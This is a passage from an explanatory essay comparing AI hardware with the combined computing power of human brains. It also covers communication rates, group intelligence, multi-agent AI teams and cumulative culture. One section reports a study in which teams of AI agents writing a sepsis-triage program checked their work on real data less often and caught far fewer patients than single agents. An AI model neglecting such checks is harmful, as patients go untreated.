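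AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date. Its later estimate, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), put the world's graphics chips and Google's AI chips together at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (range 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹). Google's chips made up less than 1% of that. The rest came from the whole market for graphics chips, including those in ordinary computers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's count of specialised AI chips. It is also probably a total of maximum speeds, according to a note added in 2024.

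### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Projected dates for AI hardware to match the computing power of all human brains assume that the hardware can keep growing, but that growth takes energy. The chips of early 2026 use about 1,340 watts per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, including data-centre overheads. At that efficiency, matching humanity would take 1.1 × 10¹³ watts if each brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is more than half of all the energy the world uses. If each brain is equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would take 1.1 × 10¹¹ watts, about what the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to draw in 2030.

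*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, which Sharma published in May 2026, starts from energy instead of chip sales. It is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 classified civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much as its planet receives from its star, or 10¹⁶ watts. Type II uses the whole output of the star, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. Humanity is at 0.73 on Carl Sagan's later version of the scale.

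Sharma's formula multiplies three quantities and divides by brain compute:

brain-equivalents = (total power × share used for cognition × efficiency) ÷ brain compute

| Input | Sharma's value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 2 × 10¹³ watts | Correct for the world's primary energy in 2024, but much of this is fuel, and turning fuel into electricity loses energy |
| Share used for cognition | 100% for the ceiling, 1 to 10% for more realistic cases | A choice; data centres of all kinds used about 0.24% in 2024 |
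| Efficiency | 10¹² FLOP per joule | Close to what the chips in use at the start of 2026 would deliver at 65% of their peak speed |
| Brain compute | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Within the counting range, but ten times Carlsmith's middle estimate |

Sharma describes the efficiency figure of 10¹² as about a tenth of the peak 16-bit performance of Nvidia's B200 chip. The paper's table gives that peak as 4 × 10¹², so the figure is about a quarter of the peak. 10¹² is still a reasonable choice.

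Using all of the world's energy for computing would give:

2 × 10¹³ watts × 10¹² FLOP per joule ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s = 2 × 10⁹ brain-equivalents

This equals a quarter of the world's population. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the same energy would support 20 billion brain-equivalents, or about 2.5 per person. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would support 200 million, or one for every 40 people.

Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine cognition today. That is true relative to present use, since data centres take a small share of the world's energy. It doesn't follow for the more demanding standard of one brain-equivalent per person, which Sharma uses elsewhere, because the central estimate falls short of that standard even if all the world's energy went to computing. Sharma also writes that the Earth would have more computing capacity if it devoted all its present energy to computing than a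 Type I civilisation that devoted 1% of its energy to it. But the formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the Earth and 10²⁶ for the Type I civilisation, so the Earth's capacity would be a fifth as large.

For the hardware that actually existed in 2024, Sharma starts from the 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts that data centres used on average. Dividing by 1.3 removes cooling and other overheads, and between 5% and 30% of the remainder goes to AI:

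0.05 × 4.7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

0.30 × 4.7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s

This subtracts cooling twice, because Sharma had already lowered the efficiency figure to allow for it, but the error is at most 30%. The range agrees well with chip sales. Epoch AI's figures imply that manufacturers had sold about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024, with a combined peak speed of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

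At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, Sharma's range equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. But Sharma later lists as a robust conclusion that the Earth in 2025 "already supplies tens of millions of digital brain-equivalents". The 2024 estimate is at most 11 million, using the highest share for AI and the lowest figure for a brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A year's growth doesn't account for the difference either, since the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would equal 2 million brains at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

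The larger number may come from a table of hypothetical cases, where devoting 1% of the world's energy to cognition gives 20 million brain-equivalents. But 1% is about four times the share that data centres used in 2024, and the table assumes that all of it goes to AI, with nothing lost to cooling. Sharma's own corrections for these two things reduce the 20 million to between 0.8 and 4.6 million. The statement therefore seems to give the number of brain-equivalents that the energy supply could support as if it were the number that the hardware provides.

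Sharma's forecast of 10 to 100 million brain-equivalents in 2030 has a similar problem, because its stated inputs don't produce a number that high. It assumes that data centres will draw 1.1 × 10¹¹ watts and that AI will take a larger share of that power. Even if AI takes 60%, the formula gives 5 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 5 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. If Epoch AI's growth trend holds, the chips sold by the end of 2026 will already have that combined peak speed. The forecast may still turn out to be right, because chips will become more efficient.

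Sharma is more careful than most writers about what the numbers mean. He or she describes the results as upper limits on physical capacity and says that most of the computing in data centres "does nothing one would recognise as cognition". The paper also warns that brain-equivalents are uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction, and that an average per person does not show who has access to the machines. It gives the inputs and formula in full, so readers can find the inconsistencies.

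Sharma also estimates what share of the world's energy would provide one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people in 2035. The answer depends on efficiency, which the paper's three scenarios put at 10¹³, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The column for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s follows Sharma's assumption about the brain, and the others use the same formula:

| Efficiency in 2035 (FLOP per joule) | Brain at 10¹³ | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁶ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
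|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ ("Current") | 0.05% | 5% | 50% | 500% |
| 10¹⁴ ("Better") | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 10¹⁵ ("Optimistic") | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

Sharma uses the scenario names for different efficiencies in different sections. The names originally described how fast the largest training runs might grow. Sharma calculates that this growth would require an efficiency of about 10¹⁴ in "Current" and about 10¹⁵ in "Better", each ten times the value in the table. "Optimistic" would require 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, which Sharma considers close to or beyond the physical limit for ordinary computers at room temperature.

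## Communication, duplicated work and organisation in groups

No single problem could use all of the 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s that humanity's brains add up to. Many problems consist of steps that depend on earlier steps, and extra machines can't start a step before its input is ready. Computer scientists describe the effect with Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* machines divide the rest evenly, then:

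speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 1% of a job has to be done in sequence, a thousand machines finish it about 91 times as fast as one machine, and a billion machines only about 100 times as fast. The total for humanity is therefore the combined speed of 8.1 billion machines, each working on a separate job. People who work on one job together also have to exchange results, avoid repeating each other's work and decide who does what.

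### How fast people can talk

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured how much information speech carries in 17 languages. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains, they multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables per second. A syllable carries between 5 bits, which is like a choice among 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits, a choice among 256. Speakers of languages with more informative syllables talk more slowly, so every language comes out at about 39 bits per second. If everyone on Earth talked at once, they would send:

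8.1 × 10⁹ people × 39 bits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second

That is 40 gigabytes per second. A single GB200 chip reads its own memory 200 times as fast.

| Channel | Bytes per second |
|---|---|
| One person speaking | 5 |
| Long-range signals inside one brain (Christiano's estimate) | 10⁹ |
| Everyone on Earth speaking at once | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Short-range signals inside one brain (Christiano's estimate) | 10¹¹ |
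| One V100 chip to other chips | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| One V100 chip to and from its memory | 10¹² |
| One GB200 chip reading its memory | 8 × 10¹² |

Relative to the communication inside each member, the links between people in a group are far weaker than the links between chips in a cluster. A V100 GPU can send data to other chips about a third as fast as it exchanges data with its own memory, whereas a brain's long-range connections carry about 200 million times as much information as the person's speech.

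The table counts bits in two ways. The figures for chips include every bit, while the 39 bits per second for speech include only what a listener couldn't have predicted. An ordinary digital telephone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry the same speech with the speaker's tone and accent. At that rate humanity would send 65 terabytes per second. This is 1,600 times the total at 39 bits per second, but only a ninth of what one rack of 72 GB200 chips can read from memory.

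If everyone talked at once, there would also be nobody to listen. If people took turns in pairs, the total would halve. But one speaker can reach millions of listeners by radio, so people can receive much more in total than they send, although the listeners all receive the same thing.

### Ten bits per second

Most other human activities are slower than speech. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. Their method is to ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting two actions as different only if the difference matters to the task. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, and English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

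2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. In a memory contest, the 2018 record-holder memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second.

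Ten bits per second is a typical value rather than a strict limit. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They also list listening to English at 13 bits per second and speech at 39. These two figures probably differ because the 13 assumes one bit per character, which accounts for what a reader can predict from a long stretch of text, while Coupé's method, which gives the 39, considers much less context. Using 13 instead of 39 would cut humanity's 40 gigabytes per second to 13.

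The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. The 6 million cone cells in an eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion, which is roughly 100 million times the information rate of behaviour. Zheng and Meister call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

They also answer several objections. If some people had photographic memories, they should win every memory contest, but the champions memorise at the usual rates. An artist who draws a city after a 45-minute helicopter flight would need about 10,000 bits to get 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 styles, or 4 bits per second of flight. Zheng and Meister also don't accept that unconscious learning takes in much more information. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop different wiring in the visual cortex, but learning that most lines lie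 within a 40-degree range instead of 180 degrees takes only about two bits.

In an interview with The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but objected that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times per second. That figure is too high because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment. Joints move smoothly and together, so most of their positions are predictable. Sauerbrei's objection still holds, but it matters more for estimates of what one brain does than for communication, since people don't pass their sense of balance on to each other.

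*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the 10 bits per second as the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, how hard a person presses a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. This makes the figure useful for comparing tasks, but it doesn't measure how much computation goes into each bit. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do 10¹⁴ operations for every bit of behaviour. Speech, at 39 bits per second, could convey the prime factors of RSA-240 in about 20 seconds, though finding them took 900 years of processor time.

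People also share a lot of knowledge, so a few words can stand for a long procedure that the listener already knows. Slow communication is therefore a small handicap when a project divides into large parts with results that can be stated briefly, but a serious one when everyone needs the details of everyone else's work at every step.

### The same work, billions of times

Much of humanity's total computing power goes to processing that every brain repeats, such as keeping the body upright, recognising objects and reaching for things. Each of the world's 8.1 billion people needs this processing, because each has a different body and stands in a different place. But a machine that replaced the world's accountants or chemists would not have to keep all those bodies upright.

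Nobody knows what share of the brain's computing goes on thinking that could be useful to other people. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. They don't estimate how much of the brain's computing power each uses. If only a tenth of it went on thinking that could be useful to others, the total for humanity would fall from 8.1 × 10²⁴ to 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

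People also solve the same problems separately. Children everywhere work out the same sums, and companies write programs that their competitors have already written. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 people and 99.996% for 1,000. Having ten times as many people makes success only about 1.6 times as likely, and about ten of the 1,000 people solve it. If everyone uses the same method, their attempts succeed or fail together, so extra people help even less. Economists account for duplicated research by raising the number of researchers to a power below one, which they call a duplication penalty.

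Some duplicated work is useful. Two people who reach the same result independently check each other's work, and a child who works out a sum learns arithmetic. Copies of an AI model need less repetition, because one training run serves them all. But the copies share the original's mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who learned separately.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

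A group can coordinate with very little communication if its members exchange the right information. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that prices make this possible for a whole economy. He thought running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the facts about people's needs and resources, but those facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper may know which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent may know of an opportunity that will be gone next week.

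His main example is tin, which becomes scarcer if a mine closes or somebody discovers a valuable new use for it. Its price then rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to a substitute. Demand for the substitute grows, so its price rises too and its buyers adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin without being told to, and only a handful of them need to know why it became scarcer.

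A four-digit price carries at most about 13 bits, roughly what a person's behaviour conveys in a little over a second on Zheng and Meister's estimate. The price is useful because it condenses the choices of many people who each knew something different. A society can therefore use what its members know even though they communicate slowly.

Hayek admitted that the adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. Prices also don't cover everything a society has to coordinate. Most scientific ideas have no market price, and the price of tin may not include the damage a mine does to a river.

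His argument also applies to a planner with all the world's chips, who would still not know about the half-empty steamer unless somebody reported it. Hayek thought such knowledge couldn't reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. A computer that could read every shipper's records would weaken this part of the argument, because it wouldn't need summaries. But the shippers would still have to record the facts and be willing to share them, and neither depends on how many FLOP/s the computer can perform.

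### Groups that do better or worse than their members

In a well-known 1972 account, the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. These losses come from poor coordination, as when two people wait for each other, and from weaker motivation, as when each member leaves the work to the others.

A group's potential output depends on the task. When people shovel snow, their contributions add up. When they try to solve a riddle, the group can do as well as its best member if the others recognise the right answer. When climbers are roped together, the group moves only as fast as its slowest member. Adding up the computing power of individual brains therefore gives the right potential only for tasks like shovelling snow.

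*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) examines whether some groups are generally more able than others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually explains 30 to 50% of the variation in their scores. To look for a similar factor in groups, the researchers randomly assigned 699 people to groups and gave each group a variety of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation.

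In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. One factor explained 43% of the variation between groups, and the next explained 18%. The groups then played draughts against a computer. Their results correlated at 0.52 with their scores on the main factor, but at only 0.18 with their members' average intelligence, which was not statistically significant. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, again found one main factor, which explained 44% of the variation. This factor also predicted performance on an architectural design task, with a weaker correlation of 0.28.

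Groups scored higher on the factor when members took more equal turns at speaking and when they were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that many people score near the maximum on this test, which makes it a poor way to tell them apart.

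In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Crede and Howardson reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation in performance across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks. In the 366 groups where researchers had also tested members individually, the members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance. Both results seem to favour Woolley's theory, but about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and affiliated researchers had succeeded in every attempt to reproduce the factor, while every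 attempt by outside researchers had failed at least in part.

*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes a larger analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl and colleagues that supports the factor, but all the groups come from the original researchers' own studies. By contrast, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences in group test scores. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one, but so small an experiment can't settle the matter either.

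The dispute is about why some groups do better than others. Whether a group beats the same people working alone is the subject of separate research, which *Collective intelligence in teams* calls "synergy". Whichever side of the dispute is right, adding up the computing power of their members' brains can't explain differences between groups of the same size. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, every group of three people has the same total of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

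### Ten thousand agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task, might avoid many of these losses. They can read each other's messages quickly, work all night and share everything their model learned in training. The best evidence for this is a proof by OpenAI's agents, announced in September 2026, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years.

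OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours. The agents that worked on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

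One person working at ten tokens per second, or 288,000 per working day, would take about 1,800 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Human mathematicians couldn't organise 1,800 years of work into four days. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, each sent a message about every 20 minutes on average, and the group wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent. So even these agents apparently did most of their work separately and shared short results.

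The agents also relied on people to organise some of their work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged a variety of approaches. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

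Mathematics also suits this way of working because one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail, and a computer can check it. OpenAI did not report running the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, so we cannot tell how much the additional agents contributed.

The project also nearly duplicated human work. OpenAI started it after its staff heard a rumour, which they later realised was about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The pair had already solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Axios, the dispute over credit that followed raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If researchers respond by keeping their work secret, more of them will end up solving the same problems.

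### Teams that do worse than one agent

Two other studies from late 2026 found that teams of agents can suffer the same losses as human groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 per person and discharge cost $500, which brings the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

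The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times and measured how the programs balanced the two goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

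Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was weaker in the news task. Neither letting the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

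The result shows that nine agents together can make a different choice from the one each would make alone. It doesn't mean that the teams were worse programmers. A program that misses more patients also costs less, so a team could score worse on safety and better on cost.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In one arrangement a single coordinator served everybody, and in another each person had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

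| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the team did. The team's problem was mostly timing. The agent that placed the order nearly always received the request at some point, but had it in view when ordering only 47 to 67% of the time. At the clinic, where agents could also see shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%).

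The coordinator resembles Hayek's single mind because it received everybody's requests in one place. It did well in scenarios with at most a few dozen people whose needs fitted into a computer's working memory. These results don't contradict Hayek's argument, which concerned economies where no one can collect the facts.

Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies. When four or eight researchers shared the budget, teams did better than the coordinator once they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable work first. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. Paliskara and colleagues also reran the cases in which personal assistants had failed. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of these with a rule that no agent could place an order before reading its messages, and in 46% without it. This is an advantage of AI teams, since nobody can rerun a bad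 week at a human company with one rule changed. But somebody had to find a different remedy for each setting.

### Is the sum at least a ceiling?

Sharma calls brain-equivalents upper limits on physical capacity, and the total for humanity can be defended in a similar way. By definition, a group can't perform more operations than its members do, even if it wastes much of their computing power. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one brain, a computer with 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s could simulate everyone's brain separately. Because speech is slow, carrying their conversations would add only 40 gigabytes per second. Given enough memory, and a way to supply each simulated brain with a body and surroundings, this computing power would be enough to reproduce what all those brains do.

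But a group can achieve more without raising the ceiling on its operations. Three people who each know a third of a route can together complete a journey that none of them could make alone. A program that solved each shared problem once and had no bodies to control might also match humanity's useful work with much less computing power than the sum. For work that has to happen in sequence, the sum is far too high, because Amdahl's law limits even a billion machines to a small multiple of one machine's speed.

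The sum can also fail to predict which of two groups will get more done. In one experiment where agents shared a computing budget, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. The average number of agents taking part therefore fell from 2.6 per team to 1.6.

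## Knowledge and tools stored outside brains

The combined computing power of all human brains grows only as fast as the population. By rough estimates, 4 million people were alive 12,000 years ago, about as many as live in Croatia today. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, each population has about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. But Croatians have hospitals, power stations and computers, because they can use knowledge that other people worked out and equipment that other people built. A comparison based on FLOP/s includes what brains are computing now but leaves out this knowledge and equipment.

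### Similar brains, greater abilities

Brains and technology grew together over millions of years. Human brains tripled in size in the last few million years, according to *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016). Early human relatives probably needed tools to get some of their food between 3.4 and 2 million years ago, but technological complexity first rose rapidly in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago, according to *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024).

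Brain size has hardly changed in the last few tens of thousands of years, while people went from stone tools to spacecraft, so more computing power per brain can't explain that progress. Simple remains also don't show that earlier brains worked less well. *Hominin cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) examined the possessions of three present-day groups of African foragers and found that these objects would leave archaeologists little evidence of symbolic behaviour or complex technology.

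Population growth explains part of the change. The writer Matt Ridley points out that the world's population doubled in his lifetime while its income grew eightfold (Ridley, in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*). If each person had produced only as much as before, income would have doubled. The rest of the growth came from a fourfold rise in income per person.

This calculation understates the effect of population in one way, because a larger population also has more inventors, whose inventions raise everybody's output. But population growth is also partly a result of the knowledge it is supposed to explain. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a feedback in which technology lets populations grow and larger populations then improve the technology.

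### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, describe a society as a *collective brain*. In their theory, a society's inventiveness depends more on how many people share knowledge and how well they are connected than on a few geniuses. New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of older ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands.

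Inventors don't have to understand why their inventions work. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites experiments in which people kept improving solutions by copying the more successful ones, without correctly understanding why they worked.

Muthukrishna and Henrich expect faster innovation where people can learn from more others, copy more accurately and try a wider variety of things. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed the same factors in a mathematical model. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. The average change in skill per generation is:

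change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β is how widely learners' results vary. If a skill is so difficult that α is eight times β, a group of 800 learners loses 0.74β of skill per generation, while a group of 4,000 gains 0.87β. A group needs about 1,700 learners to maintain the skill. For an easier skill, with α five times β, about 80 are enough. A group that shrinks from 4,000 to 800 learners would therefore lose the difficult skill but could keep improving the easier one.

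The model also implies diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the number of learners adds the same 2.3β per generation, whether the group grows from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million.

### Fishing tools in the Pacific

In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this idea on ten island groups in the Pacific. They counted the kinds of fishing tools people used around the time of first contact with Europeans, and the working parts in each tool. As Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

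Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tools (not seven times, as Ridley's column says). Its tools were also about twice as complex.

Contact with other islands also seemed to matter. Yap, which had many trading partners, had 43 kinds of tools, with five parts on average. The remote Santa Cruz group had almost as many people but only 24 kinds of tools, with four parts on average.

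Ten island groups are a small sample, and later research gave mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 societies and found that population statistically accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts, with all quantities on logarithmic scales. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports a study of North American hunter-gatherers in which the best predictor of a rich technology was the risk of running out of food.

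Modern cities show a stronger relationship. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that larger cities produce more patents per person. This could be because people in larger cities exchange more ideas, or because inventive people move there.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich designed his model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

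Some of the difference seems to have developed after the separation. At Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few learners to preserve the more difficult skills.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, replied that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People could make them easily by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, although the theory predicts that they would lose the harder skills first. They may never have had many of the other tools Henrich listed,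 as Henrich himself acknowledged. He also mentioned a suggestion that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians might never have fished.

Vaesen and colleagues also criticised the model. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill if children learned only from a parent. They found eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other explanation, and judged that only two supported the population explanation. Neither of those two accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice at one craft and could make more complex things for that reason alone.

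In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that people usually learn from their parents first and from more skilled people later. In Henrich's model, even occasional learning from experts is enough to keep the break-even population the same, though skills then change more slowly. Henrich and colleagues also disputed the count of studies, writing that it left out eight relevant ones and counted similar data three times among the negative results.

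They mainly argued that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which a census doesn't measure. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large collective brain. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can attribute a negative result to unrecorded contacts.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments with knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles in which larger groups developed better skills or products than smaller ones. But in a later experiment with paper planes, people improved over successive generations when they could learn from one other person, but not when they could learn from two or four. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that the extra examples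 may have overloaded people's working memory.

Groups sometimes make more progress when their members have less contact. *Collective minds* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and Boyd gave groups of six people a virtual task where they had to discover chemical compounds, with later discoveries building on earlier ones. Groups that worked in pairs and occasionally exchanged members got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout. Separate pairs can try different approaches, while six people in constant contact may all adopt the first one that works.

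Recent work has therefore paid more attention to connections. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024) concludes that even the limited contact between chimpanzee groups helped a few complex traditions develop. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* examines whether contact could explain the conflicting results about population, which it still describes as "highly debated". Tasmania is weak evidence for the theory. The experiments and the Pacific islands are better evidence that exchange between people matters, but they don't give a formula for calculating a level of technology from a number of brains.

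### Navigating a ship

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how people and instruments on a US Navy ship share the work of calculating its position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read their compass bearings. Another sailor writes the bearings in a log, and a fourth draws them on a chart as lines that cross at the ship's position. In narrow waters the team may repeat the procedure every three minutes.

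A sailor would need trigonometry to calculate a position from bearings with numbers alone. With a chart, the sailor only has to set a protractor to each bearing and draw a line. Surveyors and mapmakers did much of the work beforehand by measuring the coast and choosing a way to draw it on flat paper that makes the lines easy to use.

The routine also makes the arithmetic easier. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. The ship's speed in knots (nautical miles per hour) is therefore the number of yards it travels in three minutes divided by 100. If it travels 1,500 yards in that time, its speed is 15 knots.

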